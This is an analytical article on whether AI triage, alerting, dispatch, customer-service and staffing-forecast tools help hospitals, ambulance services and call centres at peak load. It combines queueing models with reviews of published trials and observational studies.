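Hospitals can't simply adopt industrial alarm limits. The average hospital in the first COVID-19 wave had 57 sepsis alerts a day across all its wards, far below any of those limits, yet Michigan's nurses could not cope. A control room operator may deal with an alarm in seconds, whereas a sepsis alert can send a nurse to a bedside. Comparing the minutes of work that alerts create with the time staff have to spare therefore makes more sense than counting alerts.

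In the invented emergency department, five clinicians have 300 minutes of working time between them every hour. Treating patients takes 210 of those minutes on the ordinary evening and 285 on the surge evening, leaving 90 and 15 minutes spare. If each false flag takes two minutes, it would take 45 an hour to use up the spare time on the ordinary evening, but only seven or eight on the surge evening. A hospital that tested its alerts in a normal week could therefore overestimate by a factor of six how many false flags its staff can handle in a surge. Even seven an hour would be too many in practice, because the wait becomes very long well before the spare time runs out.

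For a limit based on averages to work, alerts must also be independent of each other. At Milford Haven, one disturbance set off hundreds of alarms, and in 2020 one virus raised the scores of patients in every ward at once. Designers can miss this if they judge each alarm or patient separately. A single message that eight patients on a ward have worsened since morning would take less time to read than eight messages, though somebody would still have to examine the patients.

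Staff can handle more alerts if they can check them quickly and usually find something. Johns Hopkins researchers designed a sepsis system called TREWS that sends an alert only after a sign of organ damage, so doctors can see at the bedside what triggered it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts at five hospitals, compared with response rates of 6% to 45% for most systems. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Waiting for organ damage gives up some early warning. The paper also lists Bayesian Health, which sells the system, among its authors' affiliations.

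Clinicians assessed 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. If most of the slow responses came on crowded evenings, even a well-liked alert would come too late for the patients who had already waited longest. Researchers could use the hospitals' records to check when the slow responses occurred.

Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals should be able to assess an AI alert quickly and switch it off. But switching it off also removes correct alerts at a time when more patients are seriously ill. Before winter, a hospital could decide how many alerts a ward can handle per shift, who may pause them, and which nurse will check the highest-scoring patients while the alerts are paused.

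## Do triage and imaging tools help when the queue is full?

Unlike sepsis alerts, a tool that only reorders a queue can do so without giving staff extra work. It doesn't add capacity, so some patients are seen sooner only because others wait longer. This is worthwhile if time matters more for the patients moved forward than for those moved back. Reordering can change waiting times more when the queue is longer.

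### What ranking does to each wait

A hypothetical radiologist reads ten scans an hour on average, and one scan in ten shows something urgent. Software flags 90% of the urgent scans and 10% of the others. It therefore flags 18% of all scans, and half of the scans it flags are urgent. The radiologist finishes the scan on the screen, then reads flagged scans before unflagged ones.

If scans arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average waits are

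- without ranking: W = load × s / (1 − load)
- flagged scans: load × s / (1 − f)
- unflagged scans: W / (1 − f)

where s is the average reading time, here six minutes, and f is the part of the load that comes from flagged scans. A flagged scan waits only for the scan on the screen and for other flagged scans. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it, and also for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it.

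| Scans per hour | Wait without ranking | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Average urgent scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 64 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 7 minutes | 138 minutes | 20 minutes |

Ranking doesn't change the average wait across all scans. For urgent scans, it saves 8 minutes at 7 scans an hour and 94 minutes at 9.5, so it saves 86 minutes more at peak load. At 11 scans an hour, the queue would grow without limit, but flagged scans would still wait less than 8 minutes. All the growth would be in unflagged scans, which include one in ten of the urgent ones.

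Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached the same conclusion with more detailed models in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). The models include emergencies that go ahead of all other cases, a second radiologist, and radiologists who interrupt their current case when another is flagged. In these models, ranking helped most in busy, short-staffed settings.

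False flags do much less harm here than with interrupting alerts. At 9.5 scans an hour, doubling the number of non-urgent scans flagged would lengthen the average urgent scan's wait only from 20 minutes to 22, because the radiologist would have read those scans anyway. In the invented emergency department, where each false alert took two minutes to rule out, doubling the number of false alerts added 25 minutes to everyone's wait.

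Missed cases are the bigger danger. In the table, an urgent scan that the software fails to flag waits 138 minutes instead of 114. It would wait far longer if the software ranked every scan by score instead of dividing scans into two groups, because the radiologist would reach the lowest-scoring scan only when nothing else was waiting. That scan's average wait would be 47 minutes at seven scans an hour and 38 hours at 9.5, although a real evening would end, and arrivals would slow, long before then. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) identified this problem in a simulation of a German university hospital and looked for a way to counteract it. One safeguard is a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front whatever its score.

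Patients can also lose their place in the queue because no tool detects their condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a department with several AI tools, each for a different condition. A study that measured waits only for the conditions the tools detect would leave out the delay to a patient with, for example, a type of brain bleed that no tool detects.

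### Lung clots in busy and quiet hours

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly measuring the benefit of ranking scans at peak load. The study covered 11,252 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at one academic hospital between 2018 and 2022. Partway through, the hospital introduced software that flagged scans with suspected clots and moved them up the reading list. The researchers measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who did have a clot.

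| | Average before AI | Average with AI | Saving | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The estimated time saving was about 19 minutes larger during working hours, when load peaks, than outside them. The saving was statistically significant only during working hours, but that does not establish that the two savings differ. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −2 to +41 minutes, so the evidence for a larger saving at peak load is suggestive but falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

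The queueing model makes it more convincing. A new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes during working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them, and each took about 6.15 minutes to read. With three radiologists, those figures imply loads of 0.94 and 0.64, close to those on the surge evening and the ordinary evening, respectively, in the invented department. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the time saved to almost zero. Removing one outside working hours, with scans arriving slightly less often than they did, would increase it to nearly an hour.

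However, the hospital's records don't show how many radiologists were available at any moment. The department said three or four, and the model's good fit to the data depends on assuming three. The researchers also had to drop nearly a third of the original scans because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. Working hours differ from nights in staffing and patients as well as load. A normal weekday peak is also milder than a surge because the department plans for it.

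Earlier studies of similar software disagreed. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues report that one found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while two others found non-significant savings of 7 minutes and 8 minutes (from 52 to 44). They suggest that differences in workload explain the disagreement. That is plausible, since a slightly busier or quieter department would get a very different saving from the same software, but checking it would require knowing the workload at each hospital.

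### When the next queue is full as well

A quicker report helps the patient only if somebody can act on it. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that compared 93,326 chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts. AI analysed every chest X-ray that family doctors requested, and the researchers switched its ranking of the reading list on or off at random each day.

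AI ranking of X-rays cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. Patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan whether ranking was on or off. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with ranking and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues think the trusts had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests, and they advise against using AI ranking for this purpose. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, staff read X-rays on the spot and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

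The trial found no significant effect on CT or diagnosis at any hospital or in any quarter, but it did not separate days with a long backlog from days with a short one. Ranking might well save more hours on the days with the longest backlogs. Those hours would still be lost if the queue for CT scans was also long, which is probable if the same surge filled both queues.

### Emergency departments

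Triage nurses in American emergency departments give each patient a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. In a 2025 paper in the journal *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues studied AI advice on this decision in three departments of one health system. The software uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict the risk of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends a level within seconds and explains why, and the nurse decides which level to assign.

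*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) is an economic analysis of the same data, covering 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each department started using the software. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%, and the share in the middle level fell from 49% to 40%. Patients in the lower levels could go to fast-track areas, many of which don't need a bed. The software therefore moved people from the slow queue into a faster one, rather than only reordering a single queue.

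The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software after adjusting for other differences. Over the same period, visits rose by 9.6% without extra staff or space. The average number of patients in a department equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. With the medians as a rough substitute for averages, 9.6% more arrivals and 6.1% shorter stays mean about 3% more patients in the department, so the departments apparently treated more people with little change in crowding.

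Neither the length-of-stay results nor the triage results separate crowded hours from quiet ones. The economic model compares a full department with one that has spare capacity, but it assumes how they differ. In the full department, it assumes that new patients immediately fill any time the software saves and that each brings in revenue. A 5% gain in efficiency would then justify paying up to $66.02 per visit for the software. With spare capacity, the figure would be $8.00, because the department would save only on overtime and temporary staff. A different costing method, which treats every visit as equally expensive, gives $4.69 for the full department. The eightfold difference between $66.02 and $8.00 gives hospitals good reason to care about a peak-load benefit, but it is not evidence that the software had one.

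Some of the extra patients might have come anyway. At the first department, the "before" period included the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many people were avoiding hospitals. The analysis also left out the 2.2% of visits in which the patient left before a decision, which probably happens most often when a department is full. The parent company of the software's seller funded the economic analysis, and two of its authors are entitled to royalties.

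*Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* (Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues, 2026) tested software in the Netherlands that predicts which patients will need a hospital bed and updates its prediction every ten minutes. The main result was a difference of 111 minutes between the software's prediction and the doctors' admission order. For patients it correctly marked for admission, the software made its prediction a median of 20 minutes after arrival, while doctors ordered the admission after 131 minutes.

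The researchers ran the software on old records, so no patient gained those 111 minutes. A doctor may also have been fairly sure after 20 minutes that a patient would be admitted, and used the rest of the time on tests the patient needed either way. Nearly a third of the patients the software marked for admission went home. Van Der Haas and colleagues warn that the software may save less time in practice, partly because busy staff would take time to act on a prediction.

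The study divided its results by time of arrival. Almost seven times as many patients came between noon and 6 p.m. as between midnight and 6 a.m. The software was about as accurate in the busy hours as in the others, and it saved around 100 minutes per correctly marked patient. That is encouraging, but an afternoon with many patients and many doctors may be less crowded than a night with few of either. Orders for blood tests were the most influential inputs, so the software would become slower in a surge if crowding delayed those orders. Triage nurses could prevent that by ordering tests early.

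The value of requesting a bed early also depends on how full the wards are. Staff at the Dutch hospital said an unnecessary request would do little harm there. But when the wards are full, an early request only puts the patient in the queue for a bed sooner, and a bed held for someone who then goes home could have gone to another patient.

The meta-analysis *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, October 2026) pooled four studies of adults. On average, AI ranked a patient who became critically ill above one who did not 87% of the time. In the paper's scenarios, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but would wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more people. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and do not separate crowded periods from quiet ones.

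If each of the extra 120 escalations per 10,000 visits took another half-hour of clinician time, the average wait in the invented department would grow by half a minute on the ordinary evening and by about 37 minutes on the surge evening. At the lower figure of 45 extra escalations, the surge-evening wait would grow by 12 minutes. Finding even 12 more critically ill patients could justify either surge-evening delay.

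### Twice as many lung scans per radiologist

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots in an American health system from 2012 to 2024. Eight sites introduced AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Total scans were 16% higher after AI than before, and the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 hours to 3.72, and patients' death rates stayed about the same.

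The number of lung-clot scans per radiologist could have doubled without increasing anyone's total workload. Ten such scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's work, and fewer people shared them after AI was introduced (187 radiologists signed reports, down from 309). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues list changes in the workforce as a possible explanation. The 16% figure also understates the growth in scans because it compares totals over periods of different lengths, 7.4 years before AI and 2.2 to 5.2 years after it. Monthly volume rose much faster, from about 300 scans in 2013 to 900 by 2020, and then to between 1,200 and 1,600 in late 2020 to 2022.

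Growth over several years also gives a department time to adapt. Suppose a department with a load of 0.9 receives 10% more scans over two years and hires 10% more radiologists. Its load is still 0.9. If the same increase came next week, load would jump to 0.99 and the queue would become much longer. Slow growth doesn't produce the exhaustion that Kc and Terwiesch associated with days of unusually high load, either.

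The software was supposed to move scans with suspected clots to the top of the list, but the median radiologist received 99.7% of alerts after opening the scan, so the AI mostly acted as a second reader. For patients with clots, the average time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.23 hours to 3.61.

A surge might change this. The software needs some minutes to analyse a scan, so when there is no queue, a radiologist opens the scan before the alert arrives. When scans wait for an hour, nearly all the alerts would arrive in time to change the reading order. Ranking could seem useless over an average month but still help on the busiest evenings. The health system's timestamps should be enough to check whether alerts arrived in time more often on the busiest days than on the quietest.

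### Learning or leaning on the AI

Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from later scans and their patients' progress that the AI was usually right, in which case the early rejections were mostly mistakes. Or they may have looked less carefully once the AI had given an answer, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both possible and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce their legal liability.

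The other results are mixed. When the AI found no clot, radiologists still reported one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of vigilance. But the typical radiologist's rate fell steadily, so a minority who kept looking may have kept the average up. The radiologists most inclined to reject the AI's findings did so 65% of the time at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth, so they may have trusted it too much in between.

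Repeat scans offer a little evidence on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When patients were scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's finding, the AI and the radiologist agreed on the repeat scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. But under 4% of patients returned for another scan, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

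Independent experts could settle this by rereading flagged scans from the first and third years without seeing the AI's answer. If the additional findings radiologists accepted in the third year were real clots, they had learned.

In the study, radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's clot findings during the day shift, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but these differences could have been due to chance. About half of the scans came in the eight-hour evening shift, more than three times as many as in the day shift, so volume alone doesn't seem to have changed rejection much. However, we can't calculate the workload per radiologist without knowing how many were on duty.

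### Writing reports and burning out

Ranking scans doesn't change the time spent on each one, but other imaging tools aim to shorten it. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) covers 185,044 reports from two Beijing hospitals, where AI checked chest scans for lung nodules. The study compared changes in drafting time for chest scans with changes for other scans, which the AI did not read. Overall, AI seemed to add 0.86 minutes per report. At Anzhen Hospital, it saved 1.37 minutes per report, and the saving reached 2.66 minutes by the second year. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, it added 0.90 minutes, though this increase could have been due to chance.

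The saving at Anzhen was 1.37 minutes, close to the 1.5 minutes per patient that cut the surge evening's wait by an hour in the invented emergency department. But the study excluded most surges, so it can't show whether radiologists saved as much time under pressure. It left out night shifts because working patterns varied too much, and it left out the first eight months of 2020 and periods around the Spring Festival because patients were behaving unusually. Those exclusions are sensible for a clean comparison of normal working days.

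Faster reading may not make the job less tiring, especially if managers respond by sending more scans. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 Chinese radiologists. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 40.9% of regular AI users met the definition of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others.

The link between AI use and burnout was strongest among radiologists who disliked or distrusted AI. Liu and colleagues also describe it as stronger at high workloads, but their figures support this only weakly. Compared with non-users, radiologists who used AI regularly had odds of burnout 1.09 times as high at low workload, 1.32 at medium and 1.27 at high. For those who used it all the time, the figures were 1.73, 1.24 and 1.60, with the highest at low workload. Workload had no statistically significant effect on the link.

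Cause and effect could also be reversed, since exhausted radiologists may turn to AI for relief. Before adjustment, AI users read a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for non-users. The survey's workload score is based on a radiologist's usual job, including working hours, daily images and type of hospital, so a high score reflects something closer to a permanently heavy workload than to a surge.

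### What a pooled average hides

Much of the apparent slowdown in chest reports in the Beijing study probably came from a change in how many each hospital contributed. Before AI, a chest report took about 9.2 minutes to draft at Anzhen and 6.1 at Changgung. Anzhen produced 21% of the chest reports in the "before" group and 75% in the "after" group, because it adopted AI two and a half years earlier. Even if AI had changed nothing at either hospital, the average drafting time would have risen from 6.7 minutes to 8.4. The researchers adjusted for overall differences between the hospitals, but a single adjustment per hospital does not account for chest reports taking longer than other reports at Anzhen and less time at Changgung.

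Combining busy and quiet periods can mislead in the same way. If a hospital happens to have more crowded evenings after it introduces AI, its average stay can rise even though the AI shortened stays on both crowded and quiet evenings. The before-and-after study of American emergency departments could have this problem because it compared 180 days with the next 180, which cover different seasons, so a winter surge could fall entirely within one period.

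Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave the peak-load benefit unknown. Suppose that AI triage really did save an average of 15.6 minutes per patient, and that a fifth of patients came in busy periods. All of these combinations would produce that average:

| Minutes saved in normal periods | Minutes saved in busy periods | Peak-load benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | +53 |
| 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 |
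| 19.5 | 0 | −19.5 |
| 25 | −22 | −47 |

The first hospital should make sure the software never fails in winter, and the last should switch it off on busy evenings.

Sorting old records by crowding would help, but if AI shortens the queue, some evenings that would have been crowded without it will look normal, and the evenings that still look crowded will be the hardest. Researchers should therefore sort periods by something the AI can't change, such as the number of patients who arrived per clinician on the rota.

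### A trial randomised by shift

A hospital could get a much better answer by randomly switching its software on or off for each shift and defining a busy shift before the trial starts. Apart from the software, busy shifts with and without AI would then differ only by chance, as would quiet shifts. Shifts of both kinds, with and without AI, would be spread throughout the year, so winter, staff turnover and new equipment would affect them about equally.

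Woznitza and colleagues showed that day-by-day switching is practical on a large scale. But the median time to a report in their trial was 47 hours, so X-rays from days with and without ranking often sat in the same queue. Flagged X-rays would have moved ahead of the rest, making the days without ranking look slower than they would have been in a hospital that never used it. A surge makes this bias worse because the backlog lasts longer. To reduce this bias, researchers could switch in blocks of several days or leave out the first hours after each change.

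Busy shifts are also scarce. A department with three shifts a day has about 1,095 a year. If a fifth are busy, a year-long trial would include roughly 110 busy shifts with AI and as many without. If the average stay varied from shift to shift with a standard deviation of an hour, the trial could reliably detect a peak-load benefit of about 25 minutes or more. A trial across five such departments could detect a benefit of about 11 minutes or more.

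Such a trial should follow patients beyond the queue where the AI works, recording when treatment started as well as when the report was ready. It should also count harm among patients the software ranked low, since ranking can delay their care. The shifts without AI would show how well staff still manage unaided, which matters if they lose skills by relying on it. No trial has yet measured whether AI triage helps emergency departments on crowded nights, although some clinicians may assume it does and object to switching it off.

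## Does AI help dispatchers, call centres and operations managers at peak times?

Researchers working with ambulance services in two Swedish regions randomised the use of an AI tool only when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances free. Emergency departments have not run a trial like this.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied adults whom a dispatch nurse had given a low priority. Ambulance shortages mostly affect these patients, because the services usually hold an ambulance back for the most urgent calls. When an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them in the software, which randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. The dispatcher then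 talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient would get the ambulance.

The researchers later checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the sickest patient, using a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Ties counted as correct. Across 1,245 of these situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Picking a patient at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by 12.6 percentage points with the tool and 6.8 without it. They took a median of 96 seconds to decide with the tool and 202 without it, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

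The trial had no normal-load group, but one is hardly necessary for this measure. If every patient can have an ambulance right away, nobody has to choose between patients, so the tool has no choice to improve. Its whole effect on this measure, about six points, therefore comes at peak load.

That estimate is shaky. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). They used a random procedure to fill in missing vital signs, and rerunning it could make the result non-significant. The shortages were also mild, with an average of 2.2 patients per comparison. Dispatchers entered about 4,200 patients in the trial, while about 12,650 eligible patients waited over half an hour for an ambulance to be sent. Dispatchers had good reasons to leave some out,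 such as when one patient was much closer to the ambulance. But if they also skipped the comparison when they were most rushed, the trial provides little evidence about the worst shifts.

Dispatchers followed the tool in 81% of cases. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, which is more often than they actually were. That improvement would come entirely from the 19% of cases in which they overrode the tool, so its choice in those cases would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

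The software also used a coloured marker to show whether its confidence was high or low. Its choice was right 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. If they had accepted the high-confidence recommendations and used their own judgment on the rest, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had followed every recommendation. Bartolucci and Vivo's model supports this kind of selective checking when time is short, but the marker wasn't enough to get dispatchers to do it.

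### Alerts during the call

An older trial in Copenhagen used a better model but got a weaker result. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The system hid the alert in a random half of these cases. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% of 336 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes in both groups.

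Across all the calls it processed, the model found 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers found 77.5%. But the trial could include only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those arrests unaided, so the alert had little room to improve recognition. The alert doesn't seem to have sped up recognition either. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

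The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since about four in five alerts were false. The software flagged only about 12 calls a day in the whole city, so reading the alerts can't have taken much time, but acting on them would have required many more ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that a full response to every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests over 16 months and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. This could be worthwhile on a quiet night, when the ambulances would otherwise be parked, but in a shortage like the Swedish ones, each extra ambulance sent would keep somebody else waiting.

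The study did not separate busy hours from quiet ones. A rushed dispatcher might miss more cardiac arrests unaided, which would give the alert more chances to help, or might be more likely to ignore it.

Dispatchers saw the two tools' output at different points in their work. The Danish alert appeared while the dispatcher was questioning the caller and already forming an opinion. The Swedish dispatchers requested a recommendation when they had a decision to make, and it addressed that decision. Some may even have broken the rules to see it. More comparisons ended up in the group with the tool than in the group without it, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the procedure when the software showed no recommendation.

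### Newer dispatch systems

Few later systems have been tested in trials. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021, of which only two were randomised trials, apparently the Danish and Swedish ones. They judged that the two trials showed no consistent improvement. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

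A model that performs well on past calls could still overwhelm a dispatch centre with false alarms. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Norwegian model detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of other calls. Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, but they are much rarer in practice. The centre in Bergen receives about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and perhaps one or two calls a day involve a stroke. If the model were used on every call at the same threshold, it would produce roughly one correct flag and 31 false ones a day. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold, and a stricter one would reduce the false flags but miss more strokes.

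A model can find more strokes while raising fewer false alarms. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* tested a Danish model on past calls. According to *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, it raised the share of strokes recognised from 52.7% to 63.0%, and the share of suspected strokes that were real from 17.1% to 24.9%. For every 100 strokes, that means about 253 suspected cases instead of 308, with ten more strokes found. A dispatch centre could use such a model in a surge without adding to its workload, provided call-takers trusted it enough to stop suspecting the cases it did not flag. If they added the cases it flagged to those they already suspected, they would have more work.

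AI could also answer non-emergency calls itself, reducing dispatchers' workload instead of advising them. This seems an obvious use in a storm or a flu wave, but none of the 18 studies appears to have tested it in a live service. The reduction in workload would depend on which calls the AI handled. If it handled only the shortest ones and passed the rest on after several minutes of questions, dispatchers would get fewer but harder calls from people who had already waited. An emergency medical technician interviewed by Hou and colleagues complained that the AI some dispatch services use to interpret callers "ends up asking a few simple, really basic questions".

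### What ambulance crews can use

The 25 American ambulance staff in those interviews described pressure during a single call, not a shift with too many calls. Their accounts still help explain which kinds of support people can take in when they have no attention to spare.

Several of the 25 participants said that under stress they fall back on their training and work through the protocol. One described getting tunnel vision and missing things that would have come up in a relaxed conversation with the patient. They already have to use their eyes and hands for nearly all the equipment they listed. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their work, and some said they would have to check its answers against another source. One didn't want to be "talking to the patient while staring at my phone". They also doubted they would use a tool again after it failed, and another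 participant said nobody would take it out again if it lost its connection in the field.

The crews mostly asked for help with remembering and recording. Their suggestions included transcribing speech, noting the time of each action, tracking completed protocol steps, calculating doses and drafting the report afterwards. A tool that logs the time of an injection doesn't add to the crew's work when they are busiest. Those who used AI at work mostly did so after the patient had reached hospital.

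AI help with paperwork after a call can matter a good deal in a surge, because a crew still writing its report may not be available for the next patient. If each call occupied a crew for 75 minutes, including the paperwork, and AI drafting cut that by five minutes, a fleet of 32 ambulances, the number the two Swedish regions have at busy times, would gain as much time as it would from about two more ambulances. The crew would have to check the draft, but they could do so when they no longer had a patient to monitor.

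Better records might also improve dispatch. Nineteen of the 25 said they expected to receive unreliable information on the way to a call, and one had been sent to a patient with reported abdominal pain and found them in cardiac arrest. A dispatch model that learns from callers' descriptions has the same problem, which may get worse in a surge if call-takers shorten their questions.

### Suggested replies in customer service

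Call centres record how long every customer waits, so a company that introduces AI gradually could fairly easily measure how much it helps at peak times. Zhang and Narayandas studied such a rollout in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*. An American meal delivery company gave its chat agents AI that suggested replies, and randomly chose when in 2021 each agent would get it. But the study measured the agents' mood, which they rated daily from −3 to +3, and did not separate days by queue length.

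Agents who worked only in chat were about two points happier with AI. Those who also worked on phone or email, where there was no AI, were about one point less happy overall. Their mood fell on the days without AI. Zhang and Narayandas think using AI had changed what the agents expected of the job.

This could be a problem at peak times, when managers move agents to whichever queue is growing. A rush of phone calls might take agents away from the AI they are used to when the most customers are waiting. The agents with the least experience gained the most from AI, so they may also lose the most from the move. But even if the move makes agents unhappy, they may answer just as many calls.

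The benefit of AI at peak load is also easy to overlook in a large call centre. Suppose a hypothetical centre has 50 agents and six-minute calls, so it can handle 500 calls an hour. At 450 calls an hour, customers wait 26 seconds on average, and AI that shortens each call by 5% reduces this to 10 seconds. At 490 calls an hour, the same AI reduces the wait from five minutes to less than one minute. A team of five would have long waits at a much lower share of its capacity. In a large centre, AI could therefore seem to have almost no value for months before making a large difference during one very busy week.

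However, agents may already be hurrying that week, as people did in several of the workplaces that Delasay and colleagues reviewed. If they have already cut small talk, AI that drafts polite phrases will save less than 5%. Companies could check this by comparing call lengths with and without AI when queues are equally long.

### Calling in staff before the peak

A forecast takes up none of the staff's attention during the surge, and in the invented emergency department it could do far more than a slightly faster consultation. These are the average waits with the usual five clinicians and with a sixth:

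| Patients per hour | Five clinicians | Six clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8.4 | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10.6 | grows without limit | 30 minutes |

The sixth clinician saves six minutes on the ordinary evening and more than an hour and a half on the surge evening. The AI only chooses which evening to add the clinician, but that helps a lot if the department can't afford six every night.

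*Forecast-Driven Dynamic Physician Staffing in a Pediatric Emergency Department* covers evening shifts at a children's hospital in Turkey between December 2024 and May 2025. In the first half of each month, a forecasting model and an optimisation program set the number of doctors at three to six. In the second half, the department kept its usual four. Across 13,935 visits, what the study calls boarding time was 31.9 minutes (21%) shorter with forecast-driven staffing. The effects were larger during the early-evening peak, which makes this one of the few field results that point to a benefit at peak load.

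The hospital did not randomise the evenings, and the first half of a month may differ from the second. Another estimate from the same data, based on the change when the new schedule began, was 22.1 minutes. Some of the gain may also have come from extra doctors. If the program used three, four, five and six doctors equally often, the average would have been 4.5 doctors instead of four. A fairer test would give both halves of the month the same total number of shifts and let the forecast decide only how to distribute them.

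### When the forecast misses, or nobody can come

In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues tested a similar approach in an adult emergency department with about 245 patients a day. They used one forecast to set the basic rota weeks ahead and another, made the day before, to tell managers how many extra nurses to call in. The average error was 13.4% for the early forecast and 12.1% for the late one, so waiting improved accuracy only slightly.

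A forecast error of 12% can matter a great deal near capacity. If the forecast for the invented department is 8.4 patients an hour, a manager may accept a 24-minute wait and call in no extra staff. If 9.5 arrive, the wait is an hour and 45 minutes. An equally large overestimate adds one unnecessary shift. Managers should therefore plan for more patients than the forecast predicts, at least when load is high. They should be even more careful about using a forecast to send staff home. If a manager cuts staffing to four clinicians because the forecast is six patients an hour, the department can treat only eight an hour and will fall behind if nine arrive.

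In Hu and colleagues' study, a shortage of nurses was often a bigger obstacle than the forecast. Managers reported being unable to find enough nurses to fill the recommended places on 40.6% of day shifts, and following the recommendation on only 17.4%. On average, the department was 3.5 nurses short of the plan at any given time.

This makes the main result hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues estimate that the system saved $162 an hour, or $1.4 million a year, while the average wait rose from 29 minutes to 33. The department used about 2.5 fewer extra nurses at a time than before the pilot, but if it had filled the 3.5 places left empty, it would have used one more than before. Much of the saving may therefore have come from a shortage of nurses rather than a more efficient plan.

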